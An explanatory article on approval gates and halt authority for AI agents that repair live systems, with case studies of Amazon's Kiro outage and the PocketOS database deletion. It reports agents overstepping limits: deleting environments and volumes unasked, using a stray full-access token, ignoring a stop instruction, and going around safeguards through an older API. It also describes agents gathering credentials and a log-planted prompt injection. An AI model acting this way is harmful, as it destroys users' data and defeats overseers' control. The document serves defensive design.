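# Human approval and stop authority for AI agents that change live systems

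## Write actions, approval gates and the power to stop an agent

Human approval and halt authority are two controls on AI agents that can change live computer systems. Human approval means that a person allows or refuses an action before it runs. Halt authority lets someone other than the person running the work stop the agent at any time. Both controls matter most in incident response, the organised work of containing and repairing outages, intrusions and other failures. Software companies now sell agents for this work. Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes one that investigates faults in a customer's cloud services and can restart a failing service. The customer decides whether the agent has to ask first.

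### How an agent acts on a system

An AI agent is a language model that, in programmer Simon Willison's definition, "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A program sends the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a command line or a database connection. The model can only produce text, so it replies with a request to run a particular command with particular settings. The program runs the command, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which makes its next request. The loop ends when the model reports that it has finished or when someone stops the loop. Because the program runs the commands, it can hold a request until a person has reviewed it.

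Suppose an online shop stops taking orders at three in the morning. The engineer on duty passes the alert to an agent and tells it to get orders working again. The agent requests the database's log and finds that the database can no longer save anything. It checks the disk, which is 100% full. It then lists the disk's volumes, which are sections of storage that programs treat as separate disks, and finds one named "orders-old" that holds 800 gigabytes and has not changed in ninety days. Its next request is to delete that volume and give the space to the database.

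Until then, the agent has only read. The deletion is a write action, which is an action that changes something outside the agent. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026), a design for controlling what agents do to company systems, gives two other examples from infrastructure work. Draining a node takes a machine out of active service, and changing a routing rule sends traffic somewhere else.

Software needs a way to tell reads from writes. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's maker label whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. Under the standard, a tool without labels is assumed to make destructive changes, to be unsafe to call twice, and to deal with the outside world. Agent software can use the labels to decide when to ask for confirmation,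 but they are only hints. A tool labelled read-only may still delete files, so the standard requires software to distrust labels unless they come from a trusted source.

Whether an action is safe does not depend only on whether it reads or writes. He and Yu point out that a read can disclose protected data. A write that is harmless to repeat can also do all its damage the first time, as when an agent deletes "orders-old" and a second deletion would do no further harm.

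### Four reasons an agent may do harm

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. Claude Code is the company's programming agent, and the article's examples come from an internal incident log.

An agent may do more than its user asked. The engineer at the shop wanted orders working again and never mentioned deleting anything. In one of Anthropic's cases, a user asked for a clean-up of old branches, which are parallel versions of code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local copies. In the safety report published with its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI attributes such behaviour to the model's eagerness to finish the task and its tendency to treat anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. One user had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines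 (computers simulated in software). The model could not find those names where it looked, so it chose three other machines without asking, killed the processes running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost.

A second agent might stay within its instructions but misjudge how much an action affects, which engineers call its blast radius. For example, "orders-old" may not have changed in ninety days because it holds the archive the accounts department uses for its quarterly report. The Decoder reported a handful of real cases of this kind, in which GPT-5.6, running with full access and no isolation, tried to redirect a temporary directory and instead wiped the user's entire home directory.

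An attacker can also mislead an agent by planting text for it to read, which is known as prompt injection. Models receive everything the agent reads as text, and they cannot reliably tell their user's instructions from those an attacker has hidden in a web page or a file. Incident response gives attackers many openings because the agent has to read material that outsiders can influence. *Guarded Tool-Using LLM Agents for Incident Response*, a workshop paper, lists tickets, logs and tool output as places to put such instructions. An attacker who can get a line into the shop's log could write that "orders-old" is obsolete and that deleting it is the standard remedy for a full disk.

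Finally, an agent may pursue a goal of its own. It might try to delete "orders-old" because the volume also holds a record of something it did earlier, using the full disk as a pretext. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) has since reported that some agents under test in July 2026 drifted from their assigned tasks to gathering access and credentials for a group of agents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by an independent evaluator of AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, 25 of them with elements of both overreach and deception. Eighteen of the 44 came from METR's own capability tests, and METR chose those because they were interesting, so the catalogue shows that such conduct occurs but not how often.

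Blocking the action prevents the harm, whatever the agent's reason. But with any of the four reasons, the person deciding may see the same command, delete "orders-old", and cannot tell from the command alone whether the repair is sound. If the agent also gives its reasons and quotes the planted log line that misled it, that line may mislead the person too.

### Why reversibility and reach count for more than confidence

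Whether an agent should act without approval depends on how much a mistake would cost as well as how sure the agent is, as some invented figures show. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that nobody needs the volume "orders-old", and that this confidence is accurate. Losing the volume would cost the shop $2 million if someone did need it, and the outage costs $1,000 a minute. Deleting at once then carries an expected loss of 1% of $2 million, or $20,000. Waiting ten minutes for a reviewer costs $10,000, so it is worthwhile if the reviewer would catch more than half of the wrong deletions. If the agent instead proposes a restart with the same 99% confidence, a mistake adds one minute to the outage, so the expected loss is $10. Waiting ten minutes for a reviewer would still cost $10,000, far more than the review could save.

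Real agents are also less well calibrated than the one in this calculation. An agent that mistakes a shared volume for one no longer in use is confident because of that mistake, so its confidence level gives no warning of the error.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published by Anthropic, examined close to a million tool calls by agents run by the company's customers and found that 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. The figure is rough because a model judged each call in isolation. It still suggests that an organisation could hold back irreversible actions and let nearly all of an agent's work run freely, if it can identify which actions are irreversible.

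The type of command is not always enough to identify which actions need approval, because an action's reach depends on what else is happening. He and Yu describe a service that runs on three machines and needs two of them. Two agents each get permission to drain a different machine. Each approval is reasonable by itself, but if both agents go ahead, only one machine is left and the service goes down.

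### Approval gates and who may open them

An approval gate is a point where a write action waits until someone with authority allows or refuses it. Waiting actions form the approval queue. At the shop, the program around the agent would hold the request to delete the volume, notify a reviewer and run the command only if the reviewer approves.

Cloud companies recommend sorting actions by risk before human review. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, lets reads proceed without approval, assigns one reviewer to low-risk writes and sets stricter approval for deletions, payments and messages to outsiders. Fixed rules should sort the actions, because a language model that has read the same tickets and logs as the agent could be misled by the same planted text and mark a dangerous request as harmless. AWS also recommends showing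 the reviewer the command, the agent's reasoning, its data and the likely consequences. If nobody answers in time, the usual fallback is to block the action, which engineers call failing closed.

Microsoft's repair agent has an approval gate in its Review mode. The agent reports what it found, proposes an action such as a restart, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and shows Approve and Deny buttons. Only administrators of the agent can approve. In Autonomous mode, it acts and then reports. Microsoft separates approval from permission, which determines whether the agent can access a resource at all, and the agent needs both. Customers could easily miss the gate's limits. It covers operations on cloud infrastructure, but the agent can send emails and chat messages without approval unless the customer adds further rules. Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents, but its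 documentation lists Autonomous as the default for an incident response plan.

An approval is useful only if the action that finally runs is the one that was approved. Permission to delete three named machines does not cover deleting three others. He and Yu argue that knowing which agent sent a request does not help, because an agent under an attacker's influence still has genuine credentials. Their design therefore ties each approval to one exact action, target and set of parameters, and lets the agent use it only once.

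Separation of duties, a rule older than AI agents, bars whoever proposes or carries out an action from also approving it. NIST's *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, gives the example that the person who authorises a paycheck should not be able to prepare it. A strict form is the two-person rule, which lets any authorised user start an operation but requires a different authorised user to complete it. OWASP's *Separation of duties*, from a non-profit body for software security, recommends adding a third party, so that one approves, one acts and one monitors. An agent that could approve a deletion it had proposed would plainly break the rule. Approval by the engineer who set the agent to work is a less obvious problem. She is a different party from the agent, but she chose the goal, may regard the agent's plan as her own and, during an outage, wants service restored.

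### Incident command and the power to halt

During a large outage, several people, and perhaps several agents, may want to change the same system. Organisations appoint an incident commander, who directs the response and sets its priorities. Google's *Managing Incidents*, a chapter on how the company's engineers handle outages, says that only the operations team should modify the system during an incident. An agent that deletes volumes is doing operations work, so the same rule should apply to it.

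The commander's job is to restore service, so the commander may not be the right person to judge alone whether the repair has become dangerous. Emergency services have a separate safety officer for this. FEMA, the US disaster agency, describes an officer who answers to the incident commander but can stop or prevent unsafe acts. The job specification in FEMA's *Safety Officer* (2021) includes emergency authority "to stop unsafe actions at any time". Halt authority over an AI agent follows that pattern. It combines the recognised right to stop an agent or an activity with the technical means to do it. An officer who may order a stop but cannot cut off the agent's access has to find someone who can, while the agent keeps working. Google based its incident procedure on the same Incident Command System that American emergency services use, but its chapter sets out roles only for command, operations,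 communication and planning, and does not include a safety officer.

Approving actions and halting an agent differ most in what happens when nobody responds. If the approval gate fails closed, a deletion that nobody approves never runs, but an agent that nobody halts keeps running. A refusal also blocks only one action, and the agent may then propose another, whereas a halt ends the whole run.

Many users gradually move from approving an agent's actions to watching it work. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns (stretches of the agent's work) to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent, and argues that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters. The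 reasons for interrupting weaken that interpretation a little. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction, and the next, at 17%, was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In many of these cases the user is steering the agent rather than halting it. The person interrupting is also usually the one running the work, so this is not the kind of authority a safety officer has to halt work.

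Interrupting an agent is useful against harm that builds up over many steps, such as when the agent tries one stolen password after another. A reviewer at an approval gate may see only one of those steps, which may look harmless on its own. But deleting a volume takes a single call, so a supervisor who notices it a minute later is too late to stop it.

### Speed, cost and attention during an incident

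During an outage, every minute of waiting does harm, which is an argument for letting the agent act. But the system is in an unfamiliar state, with less spare capacity to absorb a mistake. The people qualified to review a write action are usually already trying to fix the fault.

Google's chapter illustrates the problem with a story about Mary, an engineer whose service was failing in one data centre after another. She was reading thousands of lines of logs while vice presidents demanded to know when the outage would end. Her colleague Malcolm "felt certain" that one simple change would help and made it without telling her. The servers restarted with his change and failed. Mary was already too busy to keep track of what a well-meaning person was doing to the system, and requests from an approval queue would have gone to her too.

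AWS warns against sending every action to a human reviewer, which leads to approvals without thought, and against sending none, which leaves the agent without limits. Another option is to have a model review the agent's actions in a person's place. Anthropic built such a reviewer for Claude Code but says it does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Careful review is hard during an outage at three in the morning, when orders are failing and approving the agent's action seems likely to restore them.

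## Two production failures: Amazon's Kiro outage and the PocketOS database

In December 2025 a billing tool for Amazon's cloud customers stopped working for about 13 hours, reportedly after an AI agent deleted and rebuilt the system behind it. In April 2026 another agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. A person could have refused either deletion if asked to approve it. The companies involved and their critics disagree about why nobody was asked.

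### The Cost Explorer outage

Amazon launched Kiro, a programming agent, in July 2025. The company sells it to customers and also wants its own engineers to use it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) reported that Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use and were tracking adoption closely.

Kiro's actions in December became public on 19 February 2026, when the Financial Times published a story citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of that story, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, AWS engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes to a system that customers use. The agent concluded that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the machines, settings and data that a program runs in. Engineers sometimes rebuild an environment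 on purpose, because a clean copy can clear a fault whose cause is hard to find. This does little harm on a test system, but a production system, meaning one that customers are using, may be down from the moment of deletion until the rebuild is complete. In this case the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon's review of the outage is an internal document, and the public accounts do not explain what Kiro was trying to repair or why recovery took so long. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) dates the outage only to mid-December.

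According to the newspaper's sources, the plan could go ahead for two reasons. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of whoever was operating them and gave them the same permissions, and the engineers involved did not need a second person's approval before making changes, which AWS would normally require. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". If Kiro worked with the engineer's permissions, it had the unintended ones too.

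### What Amazon disputes

In a public statement on 20 February, Amazon blamed the interruption on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The company also disputed how large the interruption had seemed, saying it affected one service, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of Amazon's 39 geographic regions. Computing, storage and databases kept running, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about the interruption. An AWS spokesperson told The Decoder that the region was one of two in mainland China.

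Amazon is probably right that the outage was small. Engadget contrasted it with a 15-hour AWS outage the previous October that disrupted Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo. Amazon blamed that one on a bug in its automation software. The senior AWS employee whom the Financial Times quoted called the outages involving AI tools "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon called the December outage "brief" but did not say how long it lasted, so the 13-hour figure comes from the newspaper's sources.

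TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* observed that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment. Amazon told the Financial Times that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, which concedes that they were involved but leaves open what they did.

The two sides disagree most about the cause. Amazon argued that the same fault could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. This is correct about permissions, since an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. But an engineer who knew that customers depended on the system would have had good reason to look for a smaller repair first. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures that would let an outsider judge. The two explanations are compatible,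 since the misconfigured role allowed Kiro to delete the environment and Kiro chose deletion as the repair.

The Financial Times reported that several employees had described a second incident, involving Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS, its cloud business, "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon, so the company does not deny that the incident happened, but denies that it was part of AWS.

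### Peer review, and the retail outages of March 2026

After the December outage, Amazon introduced staff training and what it called "mandatory peer review for production access". This could mean that a colleague must approve each change to a production system, which would be a full approval gate. It could also mean that a colleague must approve an engineer's access to production, after which the engineer, and any agent working with the engineer's permissions, could make several changes that nobody else had seen. Only the first kind of review would have required a second person to approve the deletion of an environment.

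More outages followed in March, this time in Amazon's online store rather than its cloud. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported four high-severity incidents in a single week, including a six-hour outage in which shoppers could not check out, see prices or access their account details. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, gave figures for two of the incidents. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and the incident caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. Amazon's assistant Q was partly responsible. On 5 March, the store lost 6.3 million orders after someone deployed a change without following the formal documentation and approval process.

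The extent of AI's contribution is again in dispute. According to the Financial Times, an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone removed the reference before the meeting that was to discuss it. In a statement of 11 March, Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If Amazon's account is right, the tool only gave advice and a person acted on it, so requiring approval for the agent's own actions would not have prevented the incident. A second reviewer of the engineer's change might have noticed the error, but only by checking the advice against a more reliable source than the wiki.

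Reports also conflict on what Amazon then required of its engineers. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report on an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the shop's technology. Treadwell reportedly planned to have junior and mid-level engineers get sign-off from more senior engineers for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Rogelberg that no such requirement existed, and said in its own statement that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false.

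The documents NDTV described may reconcile these accounts. They outlined a 90-day "code safety reset" for roughly 335 of the systems that most directly affect shoppers. Engineers changing those systems had to get two people to review the work and use an internal tool for documentation and approval, which Treadwell called "controlled friction". According to NDTV, the rule applied because of the system's importance, whether or not an AI tool had helped with the change. If so, Amazon could truthfully deny having a special rule for engineers who use AI, while still requiring more of everyone who changed a critical system. It remains unresolved whether an earlier version of the plan singled out AI-assisted work, as the Financial Times reported and Amazon denied.

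### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The deletion at PocketOS has a much fuller public record, because the founder and the hosting company both published accounts. The founder, Jer Crane, posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* on X on 25 April 2026, about thirty hours after the event. His company kept its data with Railway, which rents out servers and storage. He was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, set to run on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model.

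The agent was doing routine work in staging, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch, meaning that a key or password it was using did not match what the service required. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, though no one had asked it to delete anything. To do that it needed an API token, which works like a password for programs. It searched the machine and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for his services, and says he had no idea it could do anything else, but it gave full control of his Railway account.

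The agent used the token in a one-line command to delete the volume through Railway's API, the interface programs use to send Railway instructions. Railway's servers accepted the token as valid and deleted the volume, which held PocketOS's production database. By Crane's count, the whole process took nine seconds.

Aquino (2026), who interviewed Crane in August, reported in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* that the volume had the same name in both environments, which would help explain why an agent working in staging deleted production data. This fits the agent's reply when Crane asked it for an explanation. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. The reply is weaker evidence than the confession Crane presented it as, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will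 produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. But other people could check the details about the volume, and those details make this a case of misjudged blast radius as well as of an agent doing more than its user asked.

The reply also quoted a rule from the agent's instructions that barred destructive commands in git, the program developers use to track versions of their code, unless the user had asked for them. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the rule's wording did not cover the deletion, though its spirit plainly did. In any case, nothing enforced the rule. Crane concluded that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing."

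On Saturday morning, rental offices that used PocketOS had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

### Recovery, and the argument over fault

Crane wrote his post believing that the recent data might be gone for good, but it was recovered. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday 26 April, and that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said it took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the data as restored, apparently in full. The permanent loss therefore seems to have been small, and the harm to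 the rental companies came from a weekend without their records. Crane had publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion, so most of that weekend passed between the alert and the half hour of work that fixed the problem.

Crane and Railway give different explanations for why the backups looked lost. Crane quoted Railway's documentation as saying that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups, and concluded that the company kept the copies in the same place as the original. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explained that the deletion had passed from the volume to its backups, which made them look unavailable in the customer's dashboard. Railway also keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite, even for customers who haven't set up any of their own. Crane's complaint is partly justified, because a customer who read the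 documentation and looked at the dashboard had good reason to think the backups were gone, and could not have restored them without Railway's help.

The two sides also disagreed about the token. Crane said that Railway's tokens had no scopes, so every token gave complete control. Abdelwahab answered that Railway offered several levels of access, from a whole account down to one environment within one project, and that Crane's token had the widest. He conceded that the process for creating a token had not made the choice obvious and had led users towards more access than they needed. In a statement to ABC News, Cooper described an AI that had been "granted" a token with full permissions, but Crane had not given the agent the token; the agent had found it in a file where he had left it.

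Crane also blamed Cursor, which he said advertised guardrails against destructive commands and recommended human approval for privileged operations. He cited a December 2025 incident in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction but kept running commands. According to Crane, a Cursor staff member then admitted to a critical bug in how the editor enforced its planning mode. At the end of April, Tom's Hardware noted that it had seen nothing from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the PocketOS deletion. ABC News had asked both companies for comment.

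Railway changed the most after the incident. Customers who deleted a volume through the dashboard already had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and also delayed the deletion of backups. It promised to review how it presents access levels. The company also pointed to Guardrails, a feature that lets administrators disable certain actions for other team members. When Abdelwahab wrote, Guardrails had two policies, which restricted the creation of public web addresses and public network connections, and neither would have prevented the deletion of a volume.

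### Which controls would have stopped the deletions

By default, Kiro prompts for authorisation before taking any action, and its users configure which actions it may take. The senior AWS employee quoted by the Financial Times said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". That suggests either that someone had configured Kiro not to ask or that someone answered the prompt without studying the plan. Even with a working prompt, the engineer who had started the job would have been the one approving the agent's actions, which is a weak form of separation of duties. Still, a clear request to delete a live environment might have made that engineer stop and think.

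Crane mentions no request for approval from Cursor. If one had appeared, it would have shown him a line of code containing the operation's name, "volumeDelete", and a long identifier for the volume, but not the word "production". He might well have refused, since the task didn't require deleting anything. But a developer in a hurry who assumed, as the agent apparently did, that the volume belonged to staging could have approved the command in good faith. A useful prompt would have needed to list the services that depended on the volume, and that requires looking up the identifier.

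Requiring a second person's approval is mainly relevant to the Kiro case. A colleague asked to approve deleting a live environment would have had an obvious reason to ask what customers would use in the meantime. The evidence on whether second approvals reduce failures comes later. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally be unable to run commands in production, and that no one, "AI or not", should have so much access without peer review. Practice elsewhere falls short of this. TechTarget cited a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% did not trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. SonarSource, which ran the survey, has an interest in the result because it sells a code-scanning tool, and checking code is a different task from approving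 a command. At PocketOS, a rule requiring a colleague's approval would not have been enough to make a difference, because the agent sent its request straight to Railway, which did not check for approval.

Narrower credentials would have prevented both failures without relying on anyone's attention. If the engineer's role had not included permission to delete a production environment, AWS would have rejected Kiro's command. Amazon's own diagnosis points to this remedy. But some engineers need to rebuild production environments as part of their jobs, and an agent that inherits their permissions can do the same. For them, the remedy is to give the agent its own role, with fewer permissions than the engineer who runs it.

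The PocketOS token shows how hard it can be to narrow a credential enough. The deletion would have failed with a token limited to staging. But Crane had wanted the token to manage his services' web addresses, and if those services were in production, a token limited to production would presumably still have reached the production volume. Railway's three levels of token, as Abdelwahab describes them, differ in which projects and environments they can reach. Crane needed a limit on the kind of operation, so that the token could change web addresses and nothing else. Of the access methods Abdelwahab lists, only OAuth, which Railway designed for outside applications acting on a user's behalf, has more detailed permissions.

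A delay at the provider would have protected PocketOS even with the wrong token and no prompt. With the 48-hour rule applied at the API, Crane could have undone the deletion himself within minutes of noticing it. However, the rule only helps if somebody notices within 48 hours. PocketOS's customers noticed immediately because their systems went down. If an agent deleted "orders-old", the shop's archive volume from the earlier example, the accounts department might not miss it until the next quarterly report. A delay would also help less in an outage like Amazon's, where, as far as is known, service was lost but data was not. Keeping a recoverable copy of the old environment would have helped only if engineers could have switched back to it faster than Kiro could rebuild.

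Crane wanted a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, which is stricter than a delay. One of his examples, typing the name of the volume, would probably fail that test, since an agent that can write a deletion command can also type a name. His other suggestions, such as a text message to the owner, come closer to passing it, provided that the agent cannot read the owner's messages. Confirmation also has a drawback that helps explain why Railway's API lacked it. Abdelwahab notes that automated scripts, which install and remove software unattended, rely on the API to act as soon as it receives a valid request. A compulsory confirmation would make those scripts wait for a person, while a delay lets them run as before and postpones only the final erasure.

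Halting the agent would have come too late at PocketOS. Crane told Aquino that he was at his computer and watched it happen, and that he began to grasp what had gone wrong when he got texts about systems going down, but the command had already run by then.

### A gate nobody required and a gate the agent went around

Kiro inherited its operator's permissions, so its deletion would have looked like the engineer's own to the systems that check permissions. The Cursor agent instead used a stray credential that it could access but nobody had given it. An organisation can find excessive inherited permissions by reviewing staff roles. Stray credentials are harder to find because they sit in old files and their owners have often forgotten them or, like Crane, never knew what they could do.

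The approval gates also failed in different ways. According to the Financial Times, AWS did not require a second approval before Kiro made its changes, so there was no such gate to bypass. Railway's dashboard gave customers two days to change their minds about deleting a volume, and its built-in agent held destructive operations for the user to review. The Cursor agent deleted the volume through an older API endpoint that had neither protection. It bypassed both, though there is no sign that it intended to or knew that a slower route existed.

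The Kiro case does not fit the contrast perfectly, because it may also have involved a bypass. The newspaper's sources said that a second approval would normally be required, so AWS may have had a general rule that this engineer's broad permissions bypassed, perhaps because of the misconfigured role. Amazon made peer review mandatory afterwards, which suggests that the earlier requirement had not been a strict rule, but its public statements do not settle the question.

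An organisation that required no gate can start by requiring one, as Amazon did, but making a gate stricter does not help if the action bypassed it. More warnings on Railway's dashboard would not have stopped the Cursor agent, because it called the API directly. Railway now recommends that agents connect through a service that issues short-lived tokens, stores none of them on the user's disk and offers only a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab wrote that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but that is true at best for agents that stay inside the service. An agent with a command line and an old token could still call the API directly. The delay at the API, rather than the new service, closed the route the Cursor agent had used. Anyone designing an approval queue also has to decide where best to enforce the gate.

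Amazon had the same problem with people. The change behind the outage of 5 March skipped the formal approval process, and the systems accepted it anyway. Requiring two reviewers would not by itself have stopped someone who consulted none. The 90-day reset therefore also required engineers working on the critical systems to use an automated system that applies the company's reliability rules to each change.

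## How an approval queue for a repair agent works, and how it fails

Several designs published in 2026 describe in detail how an approval queue can work, and Microsoft and AWS both sell repair agents that ask for approval. The designs put requests through largely the same stages, but they give less guidance on what to do when requests arrive faster than people can read them.

### One request, from proposal to record

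*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a design for agents on Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run programs across a group of machines. In the worked example, an alert reports errors in a checkout service. One agent reads the logs and measurements and writes a summary. A planning agent, which never receives the raw logs, reads the summary and proposes restarting the service. Keeping the raw logs from the planning agent makes it harder for text planted in a log to steer the plan, although Podala Narasimha accepts that a misled agent can still write a misleading summary.

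The planner cannot restart anything itself. It sends its request to a gateway, a program that stands between the agents and their tools, and the gateway checks the tool and its settings against fixed rules. Reading logs needs no approval, but restarting a production service does. The gateway refuses some requests without sending them to a reviewer, including any request to delete a production service or cut its running copies to zero. Kubernetes also applies its own rules to requests made under an agent's identity, in case an agent bypasses the gateway. Those rules would not apply to an agent using somebody else's credential, as the one at PocketOS did. In that case, the design depends on network rules that stop the agent from connecting to Kubernetes directly.

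Because the restart needs approval, the gateway suspends it. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a specification for giving agents access to business applications, stores a held action as a draft, which has no effect until someone approves it. In one arrangement that AWS describes, the paused workflow sends a token to a separate approval application, which notifies the reviewer and later uses the token to resume or cancel the work. The reviewer never needs credentials for the workflow. AWS advises saving the full background before sending the notice, so that the reviewer can open that background on the page where they approve or reject the request.

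In the Kubernetes example, an on-call engineer approves the restart. The gateway ties the approval to a hash, a short code computed from the tool and its settings. If the agent changes the service name or any other setting, the hash no longer matches and the approval does not apply. The approval also expires. Zhu and colleagues add that approvals must go through a separate interface for administrators, and that the agent's own credentials must not be enough to approve a high-risk write.

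A reviewer may want an option between approving a request and rejecting it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six such options, including changing the request's settings, deferring it and passing it to someone else. A reviewer who limits the restart to one copy of the service creates a different request, so the system has to compute a new fingerprint for it.

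After the approval, Kubernetes checks the agent's permissions and its own rules once more. These checks block forbidden calls, but neither they nor the fingerprint would detect that the situation had changed. Suppose a colleague fixed checkout by withdrawing a faulty release while the restart was waiting. The request would be the same, but running it would now interrupt a healthy service. OpenPort has an optional protection against this called State Witness. The server records a small snapshot of the action's target, such as its version number, and stores its hash with the draft. Just before running the action, the server takes the snapshot again. If the hashes differ, it rejects the action, and the agent has to recalculate the impact and obtain a new approval.

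How much this catches depends on what the snapshot includes. In He and Yu's example of two agents draining different machines, a snapshot of one machine would not change when the other went out of service, so the snapshot would have to include the number of healthy machines.

Problems can also arise while the action runs. If the connection drops after a restart has begun, an agent may assume that the restart failed and request it again. An OpenPort request can carry a unique key, and a second request with the same key returns the first result instead of repeating the action. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for educational institutions that responds to security alerts by blocking or slowing traffic at a firewall. If the system stops halfway through a response, it compares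 its records with the firewall when it starts again. If it cannot confirm that the block took effect, it holds the incident for a person instead of retrying.

A good record lists the decision and the result separately. Huynh and colleagues log a block as approved even if the firewall then fails to apply it. The record should also show whether the repair worked, which is easy to get wrong. Elastic's *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*, a tutorial from a company that sells log-search software, simulates a request to clear an outdated price cache on one machine. Immediately after the approved action, the sample workflow counts matching errors over the previous five minutes. That count would include errors from just before the repair, so a successful repair could look like a failure. A better check would wait a few minutes and count only errors after the action.

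### What the reviewer needs to see

Elastic recommends that a request include the decision to be made, the evidence for the proposal, what the action will change, how far its effects will reach, and what happens if the reviewer declines or does nothing. The tutorial's sample request leaves out the consequence of declining, which may matter most in an outage. A reviewer who knows that checkout is losing every order will weigh a restart differently from one who knows that a spare machine has taken over.

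Podala Narasimha would show the reviewer who asked for the action, the agent's reasons, the exact settings and a dry-run diff, which lists the changes a command would make without making them. The diff deserves the most weight because it comes from the system the command would change, not from a model that planted text may have misled. But even an accurate diff can omit the consequence that matters. It could show that the volume "orders-old" would be deleted, but not that the accounts department needs the archive on it, unless someone has recorded an owner for the volume.

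Elastic asks the reviewer for one decision and optional notes, because an on-call engineer should not have to piece the investigation together from several screens. A proposal is too vague if the reviewer has to type in the machine's name. Elastic pauses the agent just before the first step that increases impact. Asking earlier uses up the reviewer's attention on harmless searches, and asking after the repair leaves nothing to decide.

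### How Microsoft's and AWS's agents handle write actions

Microsoft's repair agent, Azure SRE Agent, runs read commands immediately. According to Microsoft, the write commands it holds for approval in Review mode include those that give someone access to a resource. In one of Microsoft's examples, an application has an invalid storage setting. A first-line engineer asks the agent to fix it, and the agent drafts a plan to correct the setting and restart the application. The engineer's role does not permit approval, so the plan goes to an administrator, and the agent carries it out once the administrator approves. This is a sound separation of duties, because the person who requested the repair does not approve it.

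The product's tool rules weaken that separation. Administrators can write rules that deny a tool, allow it or make the agent ask first. According to Microsoft, an "allow" rule overrides an "ask" rule, and any user can add an "allow" rule for a single conversation. The tool then runs without approval, even in Review mode. Taken literally, these rules would let the first-line engineer exempt the tool that carries out the fix from approval, unless an administrator had denied it for everyone.

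An "ask" rule also pauses the agent only in Review mode. In Autonomous mode, the default for incident response plans, the system approves the action automatically. If a team writes an "ask" rule for deployments but leaves its response plan on the default, the system will approve each deployment without asking the team.

AWS Ops Agent, formerly DevOps Agent, gained the ability to change customers' systems in August 2026. AWS says the agent proposes the exact operation, its target and the steps for undoing it, and runs nothing until the customer approves. It checks that the action is safe before running it and confirms afterwards that the problem is gone.

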